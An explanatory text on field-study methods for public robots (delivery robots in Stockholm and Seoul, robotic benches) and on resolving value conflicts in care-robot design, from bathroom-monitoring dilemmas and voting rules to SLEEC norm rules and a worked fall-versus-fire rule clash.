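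A longer study is under way in Stockholm, where Starship Technologies' robots have delivered groceries for Foodora since spring 2025. Researchers follow the robots, film them and interview people on the street. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes the fleet as Sweden's first to operate without people accompanying it. The study includes 15 robots, five in the City of Stockholm, according to VTI (2026), the Swedish transport research institute. It runs from May 2025 to May 2027, according to Drive Sweden's *When delivery robots enter public spaces*.

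The Stockholm team then watches the clips with Starship, the city and the national transport agency. Each partner can notice things the others would miss, but Starship may be reluctant to point out its robots' mistakes in front of the agency that grants its permit. Pelikan and colleagues acknowledge that they have to work around this power imbalance. Their first report covers only the early months and gives no count of encounters. They mention that Christmas tree sales affected the robots' routes, which a summer trial would not have revealed.

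### Walking with the robot

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) observed delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. They first mapped the shops and pick-up points listed in the delivery apps, then ordered from the service and followed the robot. After that, they watched in both districts on weekdays, usually from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. They waited near the docking stations, followed each robot out and back, and noted its route and the people it encountered. Once they knew how the robots usually behaved, they also watched from across the street.

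The robots rarely moved aside first. People's reactions depended on the district. In the crowded central district, people walked quickly with their eyes ahead, often talking on the phone, and many dodged the knee-high robots at the last moment. In the quieter district on the edge of the city, people had time to stop and look, and some opened the lids of robots parked outside restaurants. Many of them would probably never open a courier's bag, so the developer cannot assume people will treat a robot's compartment as private.

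The time of day affected opinions as well as behaviour. Office workers on their way to lunch tended to find the robots a nuisance, while workers coming back from lunch were more likely to find them endearing, and some patted them. A survey at noon could therefore record much less favourable opinions of the robots than one an hour later.

Walking also let the researchers interview people about something that had just happened. When a woman handing out flyers gestured at a robot and told it to "move along quickly", they talked to her about it while waiting at a long traffic light. Cheon and Shin recommend working as a team, so that one person can stop to talk while another stays with the robot.

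Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, recommend looking at a place's local character, its physical environment, the activities that happen there and how people deal with one another. This can help researchers decide when to watch. For example, self-driving buses near one school kept blocking the road while parents dropped off their children, so the operators started the service after the morning rush. Researchers who came only after the rush would have missed the problem.

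### Asking on the spot

In *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator*, Yu, Balci and colleagues (2026) put three benches, two of which could move, in the arcade outside a university library. When people approached, a researcher hidden behind reflective glass made one bench roll slowly towards the others, which stood in front of a sculpture. The researchers did this 98 times in 26 hours over five days. Nobody noticed in 14 of these trials, people noticed but did not sit down in 51, and someone sat down in 33. The researchers also held 55 interviews, mostly with groups and usually lasting two to five minutes.

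Most people who sat on the benches did so out of curiosity and got up again within seconds, although the video alone might suggest that the benches gave people a place to rest about a third of the time. Twelve said they wanted to see whether the bench would move. Seven people chose the middle bench because it had no wheels, and one of them called it "the safe option".

Four people put a leg in front of a moving robotic bench. Two of them explained that they were testing whether it would stop. The other two saw it on a windy day and wanted to save it because they thought the wind was blowing it along. A researcher with only the video could easily have counted all four as hostile to the robot.

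One man sat on the middle bench to rest after leaving the library. The other two benches moved in beside him, people gathered to watch, and two children ran over and climbed on. He told the interviewer that it was "bothering" and that he had been a little afraid of attracting strangers, although the scene would have looked like a lively success on film.

People who dislike a robot are often the hardest to interview. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a two-week study of robotic rubbish bins in a city plaza, the people who agreed to talk usually liked the robots, and those who disliked them left or refused. At the library, people noticed 84 movements of the benches, and 29 of these were not followed by an interview, assuming each interview followed a different movement.

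### What the robot records

Operators' logs can cover far more trips than researchers could follow on foot. Digital Futures' *Investigating Sidewalks' Mobility and Improving it with Robots (ISMIR)* describes a Swedish project that uses data from pavement robots to study their route efficiency, their interactions with walkers and cyclists, and the effects of weather. In *Pedestrian - Robot Collaboration in Urban Unstructured Environment*, Strigina, Schrödel and colleagues used a robot with environmental sensors to study blocked paths and evasive manoeuvres along a fixed city route over four weeks.

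Logs help a team find the corner where robots stop most often, but they can mislead the team about what happened there. The airport robot's log might record that it detected people, stopped and avoided a collision, but not that a mother then had to drag her child out of its way. Someone who crosses the road before the robot's sensors can detect her won't appear in the log. A team can check for such gaps by filming a random sample of trips and comparing the film with the log. The team also needs the company's cooperation, and the Stockholm partners have already identified a possible need for rules on sharing data.

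### Why someone steps aside

Suppose a pedestrian steps aside for a delivery robot. A researcher might conclude that she was being courteous, but she could also have been afraid or in a hurry. The explanation matters because each one suggests a different change to the robot:

| Motive | What else she might do | What she might say | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | Slow down and wave it through | "It looked busy" | The robot gives way in return when it has room |
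| Fear | Move further than necessary and watch it pass | "I didn't know what it would do" | The robot slows down earlier and keeps its distance |
| Hurry | Keep up her pace and look ahead | "I didn't want to get stuck behind it" | The robot keeps to a steady path without sudden stops |

Stepping aside for a robot may not reveal whether a person is frightened, courteous or in a hurry. Suppose the team considers these three motives equally likely and expects 90% of people with each motive to step aside. Seeing someone step aside then leaves the three motives equally likely. The team needs a sign that is more common with one motive than with the others. If 60% of frightened people look back at the robot, compared with 20% of courteous people and 10% of those in a hurry, a backward glance raises the probability of fear from 33% to 60 ÷ (60 + 20 + 10), or 67%. These figures are invented, but a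 team could estimate real ones by interviewing people it has just filmed.

Even then, the team would misread one glance in three. It could test the explanation further by making the robot slow down earlier on a random half of its trips. If people step less far aside on those trips, the robot's speed was probably part of the reason they moved. The team should also ask a few of them why they moved, since a slower robot may simply give people more time to judge the gap.

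Knowing her motive would still not show whether she thinks pedestrians should give way. The Seoul robots sounded a horn or asked people to let them pass, so some people may have moved only because they were told to. *Public perception of autonomous delivery robots inside cities* (2025), a study from Gothenburg, found that people were mostly positive about the robots but thought the robots needed to adapt to them. The Chicago resident who started the petition had instinctively moved out of a robot's way with his family, and on camera this would probably have looked like a smooth encounter. A developer who let the robot expect people to give way because they usually do would be treating a habit as a norm.

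### Where watching and asking disagree

Survey answers in San José partly matched how people behaved around the robots. More than 90% of those surveyed reacted positively, and the most common response the students saw was taking pictures, often with a smile. More than 80% said they felt safe or very safe, although the observers recorded close calls with pedestrians. These results are compatible because the robots hit nobody and most people could easily move, but someone who cannot step aside quickly has less reason to feel safe. In the longer interviews, the main safety concern was that robots might block the way for disabled people, though none of the 39 interviewees mentioned seeing or hearing of this.

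The city of Stockholm has received barely any complaints about the robots, and VTI reports that many people find them cute. The only problem VTI mentions is slight congestion outside a Foodora warehouse where the robots park. But complaints are a poor measure of what people put up with, because few will contact the city about a robot that delays them for three seconds, even if it happens every morning.

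At the airport, the cleaning staff said the robots saved them time, but the researchers saw staff supervising the machines and sometimes cleaning the same floor again. The robots may still save time if supervising them takes less time than mopping. Timing the cleaners with and without the robots could show whether this is the case.

### Novelty and the people who stay away

People's first reactions to a new robot often do not last. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) cites research showing that engagement drops or changes as the novelty fades, and that people's expectations of the robot may change too. It also notes that few studies follow the same individuals over repeated encounters. Most people in the rubbish-bin study were meeting the robots for the first time, and the bench study covered only first encounters. Cheon and Shin avoided much of the problem by choosing districts where the robots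 were already well established.

People may ignore a robot because they haven't noticed it rather than because they have got used to it. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of how bystanders respond to a robot that shows uncertainty, most passers-by did not notice the robot. More of them glanced at it once it made a sound.

A robot can also appear to become more acceptable because the people it bothers have gone elsewhere. Suppose 100 people use a street every day, and 30 of them swerve to avoid the robot in its first month. Six months later, 20 of those 30 have switched to another street and nobody else has changed their behaviour. Researchers would see the share of people swerving fall from 30% to 12.5% (10 out of 80), and might conclude that people were growing comfortable with the robot.

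To find this mistake, the team needs to count people on the street before the robots arrive, because repeating the observation more often would not reveal it. The count needs to include how many people use wheelchairs or white canes, and the team needs to repeat it later on the same street and nearby ones. A comparable area without robots would show whether the weather or a closed shop explains the change. The team can also ask local disability groups whether their members have changed their routes. In a care home, it could check whether any residents have stopped using the corridor when the robot is there.

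### Visible researchers and consent

People may behave differently when they see someone watching. The San José students kept their distance from the robot for this reason. At the library, the researchers waited about five minutes between bench movements, so that people who had seen one interview would be less likely to guess what was going on. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin found that writing in a notebook could make people take them for investigators or journalists, so they took notes on their phones. A delivery rider they approached thought they were missionaries and said he was busy, but he apologised and agreed to talk once they had explained.

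The airport researchers walked close to the robots with their cameras in view and wore signs saying that they were recording for research. Some passengers glanced at them, but nobody asked who they were. Their presence may still have made passengers more patient with the robot, because a robot with a cleaner and two people filming it looks well supervised.

Hiding the researchers reduces this influence but makes it harder for people to object. Neither the airport nor the library team asked everyone who walked past for consent to film. Brown and colleagues considered this impractical with many hundreds of passers-by. They had written permission from the airport authority and consent from the cleaning staff who guided them, and they turned the camera away from bystanders who seemed uncomfortable. The library team asked for consent before interviews. Both teams blurred people's faces.

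Brown and colleagues followed guidelines that do not require consent where people do not normally expect privacy, and noted that the airport already films passengers extensively. But people can still mind being filmed in public, as the office-window study of the plaza showed. A resident does expect privacy at her doorway, so a team filming the lunch robot there would need her permission and would have to give her an easy way to have the camera switched off.

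### A checklist for public deployments

Much of the practical knowledge about such studies never reaches a published paper, so new teams repeat old mistakes. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, collected what they had learned from their own deployments, revised it after interviews with six other researchers and put it on a website. It has 48 topics in a grid of three phases and three domains. Each topic is a card with specific steps on the back. This table gives one example from each part of the grid:

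| Phase | Robot | Human | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Visit the site | Plan how to protect data | Plan for accessibility |
| During | Maintain the robot | Support members of the public | Keep the public informed |
| After | Take the robot back safely | Process the data, for instance by blurring faces | Tell people the results |

The card on site visits advises visiting at the time of day planned for the study, testing the Wi-Fi in several places and looking for surfaces that could stop the robot, such as tactile paving. The card on supporting the public recommends giving people a way to contact the researchers, for example to have their data removed, and preparing an answer to "What is the robot doing?"

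One member of the team tried the checklist during a deployment in a university rotunda. It reminded the people handling the robot to record unusual behaviour, and they noted that more people than usual stayed inside on a rainy day. Without that note, someone analysing the data later might have thought people stayed because of the robot. Even with the checklist, the robot had to move more than expected because of the crowd, and one of its motors overheated.

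All six interviewees thought the checklist could be useful, but Liang and colleagues did not compare teams that used it with teams that did not. They also had no expert from the global south. The checklist deals mainly with running a deployment, so a team still has to decide which behaviour to look for and what it means. Users can edit the cards, so a team studying a pavement robot could add one for counting pedestrians before the robot's first trip, since the team cannot get that count later.

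## Deciding when values or people conflict

After the interviews, scenario studies and field observation, a team usually finds that no single robot can do everything people want. In the Swiss nursing home, for instance, some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, but caregivers feared they would fall. Before choosing, the team should work out what kind of conflict it has, because that affects who should settle it.

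Some conflicts lie within one person. A resident may want privacy in the bathroom and also want help within minutes if she falls there. Both wishes are hers, so she is normally the right person to weigh them, and she may change her mind after a bad fall. Other conflicts lie between people or groups. Someone will lose under any decision, so the team needs a procedure that the losers can regard as fair. Finally, what people want can conflict with what is right or lawful, and more interviews cannot settle that conflict. Even if all the staff and relatives wanted to film residents undressing, the law might still require each resident's consent.

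In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) advise designers to treat most value tensions as constraints on the design rather than as choices between values. A team should therefore look first for a design that gives both sides most of what they need.

### Filming in the bathroom

All three kinds of conflict arise in a dilemma from *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers were developing Dori, a teddy bear robot for frail older people who live at home. In the dilemma, Mr A has nearly fallen twice, so he leaves the bathroom door open and lets the robot monitor him, but he does not want it to do so while he undresses. The researchers asked 22 caregivers and 25 nurses and other medical workers what the robot should do. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where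 7 means full agreement with the statement.

| Statement | Caregivers | Medical staff | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's watching is treatment, not a harm to dignity | 6.05 | 4.88 | 0.036 |
| Filming by a robot does not harm dignity | 5.23 | 3.96 | 0.054 |
| Older people or their guardians should be able to change the privacy settings | 4.86 | 5.08 | 0.741 |
| The robot should stop filming at once if told to | 3.82 | 5.28 | 0.018 |
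| Detecting falls matters more than privacy | 6.41 | 5.48 | 0.046 |
| Telling the family about bowel movements and health does not invade privacy | 5.82 | 4.72 | 0.047 |

The clearest split was over whether the robot should stop filming at once. Kim and colleagues suggest that caregivers see observation as part of their job, like giving medicine. But the caregivers' average of 3.82 is close to the middle of the scale, so they may have been undecided or divided. None of the six differences has a p-value below about 0.008, the threshold under a strict correction for asking six questions. Caregivers were more willing to put monitoring first on all six questions, but the same 47 people answered every question, so the six results are not independent. The split is plausible, but the study needs repeating with more people.

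The researchers' solution was to change what the robot records. Dori's software finds points such as the shoulders, hips and knees in each camera image and works out the person's posture from their positions. A sudden change in the angle of the hips, for example, suggests a fall. Users can set the robot to record only that a fall has happened, so caregivers still get their warning but no pictures are stored for anyone else to see.

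This removes only part of the conflict. The camera still points at Mr A while he undresses, and he objected to being monitored at all, not just to being recorded. A pressure mat on the bathroom floor might suit him better.

For the remaining choices, Kim and colleagues followed the caregivers, because the robot would take over some of their work. If a user tells Dori to turn off the camera, Dori first explains why the camera is needed and turns it off only if the user refuses again. If Dori is carrying out a task for a caregiver, it may ask up to three times. The medical staff had preferred that the robot stop at once. The study included no older people and assumed that they would share their families' goals, but Mr A's dilemma is difficult because he may not want what his family wants.

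In another dilemma, Mr K refuses his lunchtime medicine because it makes him too sleepy. Both groups opposed having the robot give up at his first refusal. Dori stops after three prompts and informs his family and medical staff. Mr K may still be right, despite the groups' agreement. His sleepiness may be a good reason to change the prescription, so the robot should report it along with his refusal.

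General support for care robots doesn't help much in deciding such cases. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* cites a representative survey in which three-quarters of people approved of a robot that reminds someone to take medicine, eat or drink. Approval was 65% for a robot that helps someone up after a fall, and it fell as tasks became more intimate. A developer therefore can't assume that people who want a robot's help after a fall would also accept its camera in the bathroom.

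### Putting autonomy first

A team could instead decide in advance which value should take priority. The philosophers Sorell and Draper (2014) proposed six values for robots that support older people at home: autonomy, safety, independence, privacy, social connectedness and enablement, which means helping someone gain or regain an ability. They argued that autonomy should come first when these values conflict.

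They later explored this order in 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Each group consisted of older people, of relatives and friends who cared for them, or of professional carers. The groups discussed four stories, including one about Louis, who falls often but usually gets up by himself. He has chosen not to let his robot alert anyone, so he has spent a long time on the floor.

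Most participants looked for a compromise before ranking any values. If no compromise worked, older people tended to think that the user's wishes should prevail, while professional carers were less willing to defer to the user. Overall, participants tended to put autonomy ahead of every other value, except safety when someone risked serious harm. In Louis's case, the predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help even if he objected. Participants usually suggested giving him time to get up first. He could choose, within limits, how long the robot waited and perhaps whom it called, but he could not turn the alarm off.

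The effect of ranking autonomy first, except for serious harm, depends heavily on where the exception begins. One professional carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot, but the groups did not agree on a figure. A two-minute limit would often make the robot override Louis when he was about to get up, but with a two-hour limit he might be badly hurt before anyone came.

The evidence for the six values themselves is weaker than it might seem from the number of participants. The researchers wrote the stories to bring those values into conflict and then looked for them in the transcripts, so they could easily have missed other values. The stories also involved one user per home, whereas in a care home one resident's choice often affects the others.

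Some participants assumed that the user had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived and should keep to them. Sorell and Draper support such agreements if the user first learns what the robot can do and tries living with it, and if she can normally veto sharing her data with particular people. An agreement lets Louis decide, while he is well, what should happen if he is lying on the floor and cannot answer. But one carer suggested that people sign to accept the robot instead of going into a care home, and a signature given under that pressure is weak evidence that the person wants the robot's alarm.

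### Ranking, averaging and excluding

A ranking of values is easy to explain, and a developer can check whether the robot follows it. It also stops staff from changing the priorities whenever they are busy. Its main fault is that it ignores how much of each value is at stake. If safety always came first, the robot could stop a resident from going for a walk because of a tiny risk of a fall.

The order of values also depends on who ranks them. Zhong and Schmiedel describe another study in which caregivers and care recipients named the social benefits they hoped care robots would bring, and experts from the care and robot industries then ranked those benefits. The experts put technological innovation near the top and autonomy lower down. They were judging benefits to society, so their list does not directly contradict Sorell and Draper's. But if a developer used it to settle Mr A's case, industry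 experts would be deciding how much Mr A's privacy counts.

Averaging people's ratings avoids this problem by giving everyone an equal say, and it takes account of how strongly they feel. Imagine that a care home wants to detect falls in its shared lounge. Option A stores video, so that staff can see how each fall happened and try to prevent the next one. Option B tracks posture and stores no images. Twenty residents rate both from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (very good). Option A gets sixteen 5s and four 1s, and option B gets twenty 4s:

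- Option A: (16 × 5 + 4 × 1) ÷ 20 = 4.2
- Option B: (20 × 4) ÷ 20 = 4.0

Averaging picks A, and so would a simple vote, by 16 to 4. But four people would then have to put up with a camera they find completely unacceptable or stay out of the lounge, even though everyone was fairly happy with B.

The average also assumes that the scores measure how much each person gains or loses. Compared with B, option A gives sixteen people one more point each and four people three fewer, so its total is four points higher (16 − 12). If the loss to each objector were really worth more than four points, B would have the higher total. A five-point scale cannot show this, because someone who finds the camera humiliating and someone who finds it merely unacceptable can both only answer 1.

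The value dams and flows method gives strong objections more weight. The team first removes any option that even a small share of people strongly oppose (a "dam"), then favours the remaining options that many people like (the "flows"). Researchers have set the threshold for removing an option at about 7% to 10% of people, though Friedman and colleagues call the right level an open research question. Researchers have used the method to rule out security features that patients with implanted heart devices found objectionable, and to decide what data a phone app should not collect about teenagers.

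In the lounge, 20% of residents strongly oppose A, so a 10% rule excludes it and selects B. The next table compares the two methods as the number of objectors changes. In each case, residents who don't object give A a 5, and all twenty residents give B a 4.

| Residents who give A a 1 | A's average | Averaging picks | 10% rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | A | A |
| 2 | 4.6 | A | B |
| 4 | 4.2 | A | B |
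| 5 | 4.0 | Tie | B |
| 6 | 3.8 | B | B |

With only 20 people, each person counts for 5%, so limits of 7% and 10% both mean two objectors. A single resident could therefore decide the result. The rule can also miss objections that are common in the wider population. If 10% of all potential residents would strongly oppose an option, a random sample of 20 has a 39% chance of including fewer than two of them.

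The rule gives no special protection to a lone objector, who may be the only resident with a good reason to fear being filmed, such as a violent former partner. But it gives any two people a veto, even if they object out of prejudice or exaggerate to get their way. It can also exclude every option, including doing nothing. For example, three residents might find it unacceptable to have no fall detection, while two others reject posture tracking. A team should treat a strong objection as a reason to find out more before removing the option.

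### Discussion and asking at the time

In deliberation, people explain their reasons to each other and may change their minds before they decide. Four ratings of 1 cannot show whether residents object to the camera itself, the stored video or who can watch it. If they say they object only to night staff watching the video, the home could restrict access and everyone might accept A. In the focus groups, participants arrived at a delayed alarm for Louis, an option that a vote between "alarm" and "no alarm" would have excluded.

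Discussion takes time, favours people who speak confidently, and can turn into pressure. One professional carer imagined telling Louis that the service could not support him at home unless he accepted the alarm. This may be an honest account of what the service can do, but Louis could hardly refuse. A separate residents' meeting with an independent chair would make it easier for residents to disagree with staff.

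Fahri Yetim, an information systems researcher, draws on discourse ethics, which judges a decision partly by whether the people it affects could debate it on fair terms. Yetim criticises value sensitive design for lacking explicit methods for such a debate, including methods for justifying trade-offs. Friedman and colleagues recommend a good deal of discussion when one value directly hinders another, but they list resolving value tensions among the areas that most need new methods.

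Sometimes the team can leave the decision open and have the robot ask the person at the time. A resident can let the robot in on Monday and send it away on Tuesday, and nobody has to predict her mood. This works particularly well when the conflict is within one person. It does not work if she is unconscious, and may not work if she has severe dementia. She also cannot consent for everyone else in the lounge. Frequent questions are tiring, and repeating one after she has said no, as Dori does, starts to put pressure on her.

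A team can combine these methods. It can let each resident make the choices that affect only her, and ask in advance what she would want if she later became unable to answer. For shared spaces, it can look for a design that avoids the conflict, discuss any strong objections, and use average ratings only to choose among options that nobody has good reason to reject. It should also record whose wishes it did not follow and why, so that the home can reconsider the decision if a better sensor becomes available or the residents change.

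### When people agree on something unjust

All these methods start from what people want or expect, and people can want unjust things. Philosophers who criticise norm-compliant robots, meaning robots built to follow social norms, have described seven troubles with them. Each could arise in a care home:

| Trouble | Example |
|---|---|
| Bias towards one group's norms | The robot greets everyone with a custom that only the largest cultural group shares |
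| Paternalism | Managers decide that residents ought to eat together, and the robot keeps urging a woman who prefers to eat alone |
| Tyranny of the majority | Sixteen residents choose video in the lounge, and the other four have to live with it |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most care workers dislike entering rooms unasked, but each believes the others approve, so nobody objects when the robot does it too |
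| Paths of least resistance | Staff agree that they should wait at doors but walk in out of habit, and the robot copies them |
| Outdated norms | Residents stop shaking hands during a flu outbreak, but the robot still offers its hand |
| Norm change caused by robots | Staff stop dropping in for a chat because the robot now makes the evening visit |

Pluralistic ignorance can prolong a serious injustice. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found in the 1970s that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict racial segregation of neighbourhoods. Those who disagreed kept quiet, which made the norm look more popular than it was. A robot that learned only from what people did or said in public would also have overestimated support for segregation.

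A team can check whether an apparent custom reflects what people want by asking them privately what they think and how many colleagues they think agree with them. If 14 of 20 care workers want the robot to wait at the door, but on average they guess that only six do, the home's apparent custom is a poor guide to what its staff want. Recruiting people from missing groups can reduce bias, and repeating the survey can reveal outdated norms.

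Solving one problem can make another worse. If managers avoid paternalism by letting residents vote, the majority can overrule everyone else. A robot that updates its norms quickly might mistake one visitor's rudeness for a new custom, but updating slowly could hold back a change that people want.

One defence of norm-compliant robots is that robots that ignored norms would be worse, because people use norms to predict each other and would find such robots confusing and often offensive. This defence is convincing for conventions, such as which side of a corridor to use, where any shared rule is better than none. It is much weaker when a norm determines who has to give way or whose privacy counts, because a predictable rule can still be unfair. The critics recommend that developers involve marginalised groups and ask whether people really endorse the norms they follow, but not that developers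 abandon norm-compliant robots.

These steps would help the team understand people's views more accurately, but a majority could still want something unjust. To judge whether it is unjust, the team needs a standard that does not come from the survey.

### Whether the method has its own standard

Value sensitive design may not provide such a standard, since its critics doubt that it can even separate moral claims from preferences. *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, which discusses an alternative called capability sensitive design, adds that value sensitive design gives designers no moral justification for ranking values or trading one off against another. In the lounge, value sensitive design would help a team discover that four residents object to the camera, but not decide how much their objection should count.

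One reply is that the method does include moral commitments. Friedman and colleagues ask teams to state at the outset which values a project will support. The method's website, *About VSD*, distinguishes these project values from those of designers and stakeholders. If a home committed to protecting residents' privacy before anyone voted, the sixteen could not simply outvote the four. But stating a commitment does not justify it. Another home could commit just as openly to saving staff time, and showing that it had chosen badly would require some further reason.

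In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) propose supplying that reason with a mid-level ethical theory, which guides particular decisions without settling what ultimately makes an act right. This would help with clear cases. For example, a principle of respect for persons rules out filming Mr A undressing merely to save a caregiver a walk. The theory helps less when the same principle supports both sides, as with Louis, who may be badly hurt if the robot respects his refusal.

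Moral theories also conflict, and people disagree about which is correct, so adding one does not end the disagreement, according to slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. The slides also cover official lists of principles, such as those from the European Union's expert group on AI. These may reflect a legitimate consensus in society, but they can be too general for a particular case, and an authority's endorsement does not make a principle right.

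A more modest position is to treat people's answers as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, about what a robot ought to do. In *The moral psychology of value sensitive design*, Umbrello (2018) takes a similar view of moral intuitions, which he considers insufficient for judging a new technology but very useful for informing responsible innovation. An ethicist working alone might never learn that residents avoid the lounge when the camera is on, but the residents may not notice that the rule they prefer keeps one of their neighbours out.

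This position is useful only if the team says what would lead it to overrule a popular answer. It might do so if the answer rested on a false belief, such as that the camera was switched off at night, or if it took away something no vote should remove. The home could decide, for instance, that nobody should have to appear in stored video to use a shared room. That would rule out option A, however many residents liked it.

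If staff would have used the video to prevent several serious falls a year, protecting four people's privacy would make other residents less safe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is right, and a survey cannot settle the question. It is still better for the home to decide openly, after considering figures on falls and the objectors' reasons, than to leave the choice to an engineer who has to pick a default setting.

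## Writing the findings as rules that can be checked

Once a care home has decided that its lunch robot should respect residents' privacy at their doors, someone has to turn that decision into instructions that an engineer can implement and a tester can check. Wording the instructions involves further choices about values, and two methods help a team make those choices openly. A value hierarchy traces each requirement back to a value, and SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms in a form that software can check.

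### From a value to a requirement

A value hierarchy links a value to norms, and the norms to technical requirements. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, explains that a team can build one from either end. The team can start from the value and ask what it requires in a particular setting, or start from a requirement and ask what purpose the robot would serve by meeting it.

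One resident in the Swiss nursing home said that the robot should not enter without permission. The requirement in this table is only one way of meeting that request:

| Level | At the resident's door |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy, in the sense of control over who comes into the room |
| Norm | The robot does not enter without the resident's permission |
| Requirement | After knocking, the robot stays outside until the resident says yes or opens the door |

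Working upwards from rules to values can reveal values that nobody has mentioned. For example, the knocking robot alerts staff after 60 seconds without an answer. This rule serves safety rather than privacy, so the team should list it under safety and ask residents whether they want it. The figure of 60 seconds can't be deduced from the word "safety". IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European farming-technology project, describes moving between the levels as translation rather than deduction.

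The rule depends on what people mean by the value. Van de Poel distinguishes three ideas of privacy for personal data: keeping information secret, controlling who receives it, and sharing it only in ways that suit the setting, as when a patient tells a doctor something but not an employer. These ideas can be applied loosely to the door. If privacy means secrecy, the robot might enter with its camera off. If it means control, the robot would wait for permission. If it depends on the setting, the robot might enter at lunchtime, when staff normally do, but not at night.

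The Swiss resident who wanted the robot to knock and come in may care about privacy too, but disagree about what it requires. Van de Poel distinguishes this kind of disagreement from disputes over whether a value is relevant, how important it is, or what it means. Disagreements about what a value requires are often the easiest to settle, because the home can set the robot differently for each resident.

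### The SLEEC process

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out how users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers can write rules together. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) extends the process to checking the rules and building or cancelling the robot. Its example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. ALMI can fetch ingredients for a pasta dish, give reminders and call for help.

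| Step | What the team does | Example from the home-care robot |
|---|---|---|
| List capabilities | Records what the robot can sense and do | It can detect a person on the floor and call for help |
| Choose principles | Decides which principles apply | Preventing harm, respecting autonomy |
| Find proxies | Picks something the robot can measure or do to represent each principle | Agreeing to a call represents autonomy |
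| Write rules | States triggers, responses, deadlines and exceptions | Call after a fall, unless the person does not agree |
| Check | Looks for contradictions and gaps | A refusal after a fall can block a call about a fire |
| Build | Puts the rules into training data and control software | The software blocks calls that the rules forbid |
| Verify | Tests whether the design can break a rule | The robot finishes its task before responding to a fall |
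| Deploy or cancel | Stops if any step cannot succeed | The robot cannot tell whether someone is conscious |

The team often has to return to an earlier step. It may remove a camera because of privacy concerns, or find that a robot that can tell when someone is ill also needs a way to fetch help. Work on the norms for ALMI led to a new capability, checking whether the user was busy before announcing a meal.

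Townsend and colleagues take their principles from law, professional codes, religion, custom and the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven duties, which includes justice and not harming others. Unlike Sorell and Draper, who put autonomy first, they don't rank the principles in advance. They expect the people consulted to judge which principle matters most in each situation, and they accept that some conflicts will remain.

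Each rule begins with a trigger and a response, such as "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". A defeater is an exception, introduced by "unless", that cancels the response or replaces it. Townsend and colleagues show how defeaters accumulate with the example of a robot that helps someone dress:

1. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. This respects her autonomy.
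2. Unless she is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. This protects her privacy but overrides her instruction.
3. Unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. This avoids upsetting her further, at a cost to her privacy.

After adding each exception, the team checks whether the change has created a new problem. Here, the last exception means the user must become very upset to get what she asked for. The conflict also depends on what privacy means. If privacy means control, a woman who asks for the curtains to be open is exercising her privacy rather than losing it. The robot could tell her that people may see her and ask whether to go ahead, but this would not help someone who cannot understand the question.

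When a rule has several exceptions, their order matters. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. Normally, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Later exceptions override earlier ones, so a patient in pain doesn't just receive more encouragement. However, the robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient, so it could show the next exercise to someone who finished every repetition in pain, unless other software intervened.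 De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe problems to that software.

### Three rules for a home-care robot

These are the sample rules that Calinescu and colleagues give for ALMI:

| Rule | When | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | It is time for a meal | Tell the user within 10 minutes | She is occupied, in which case it reminds her later |
| Smoke | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exception |
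| Fall | Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes |

The meal rule does not say how much later the reminder should come. A robot could postpone the reminder, never give it and still comply with all three rules. For a user with memory problems, this could mean a missed meal. The team could add a rule that the robot must give the reminder within, say, 30 minutes of postponing it. The team would then have to decide whether the robot may interrupt the user if she is still busy.

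### A fall followed by a fire

The smoke and fall rules can contradict each other. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm sounds. The fall rule forbids a call for four minutes after the fall, while the smoke rule requires one within two minutes of the alarm.

Let the ban last P minutes and let the call be due within D minutes of the alarm. If the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, the call is due by minute *a* + D. The robot can obey both rules only if this is later than P, when the ban ends. The rules therefore clash whenever:

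*a* ≤ P − D

With P = 4 and D = 2, the two rules clash if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. For example, an alarm at minute 1 makes a call due by minute 3, but the ban lasts until minute 4. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the call is due by minute 5, so the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time.

Calinescu and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. Their table of rules has a four-minute ban, but their discussion describes a three-minute ban and a clash if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. The three-minute window is wrong either way, because a four-minute ban would give a window of two minutes (4 − 2) and a three-minute ban would give only one (3 − 2).

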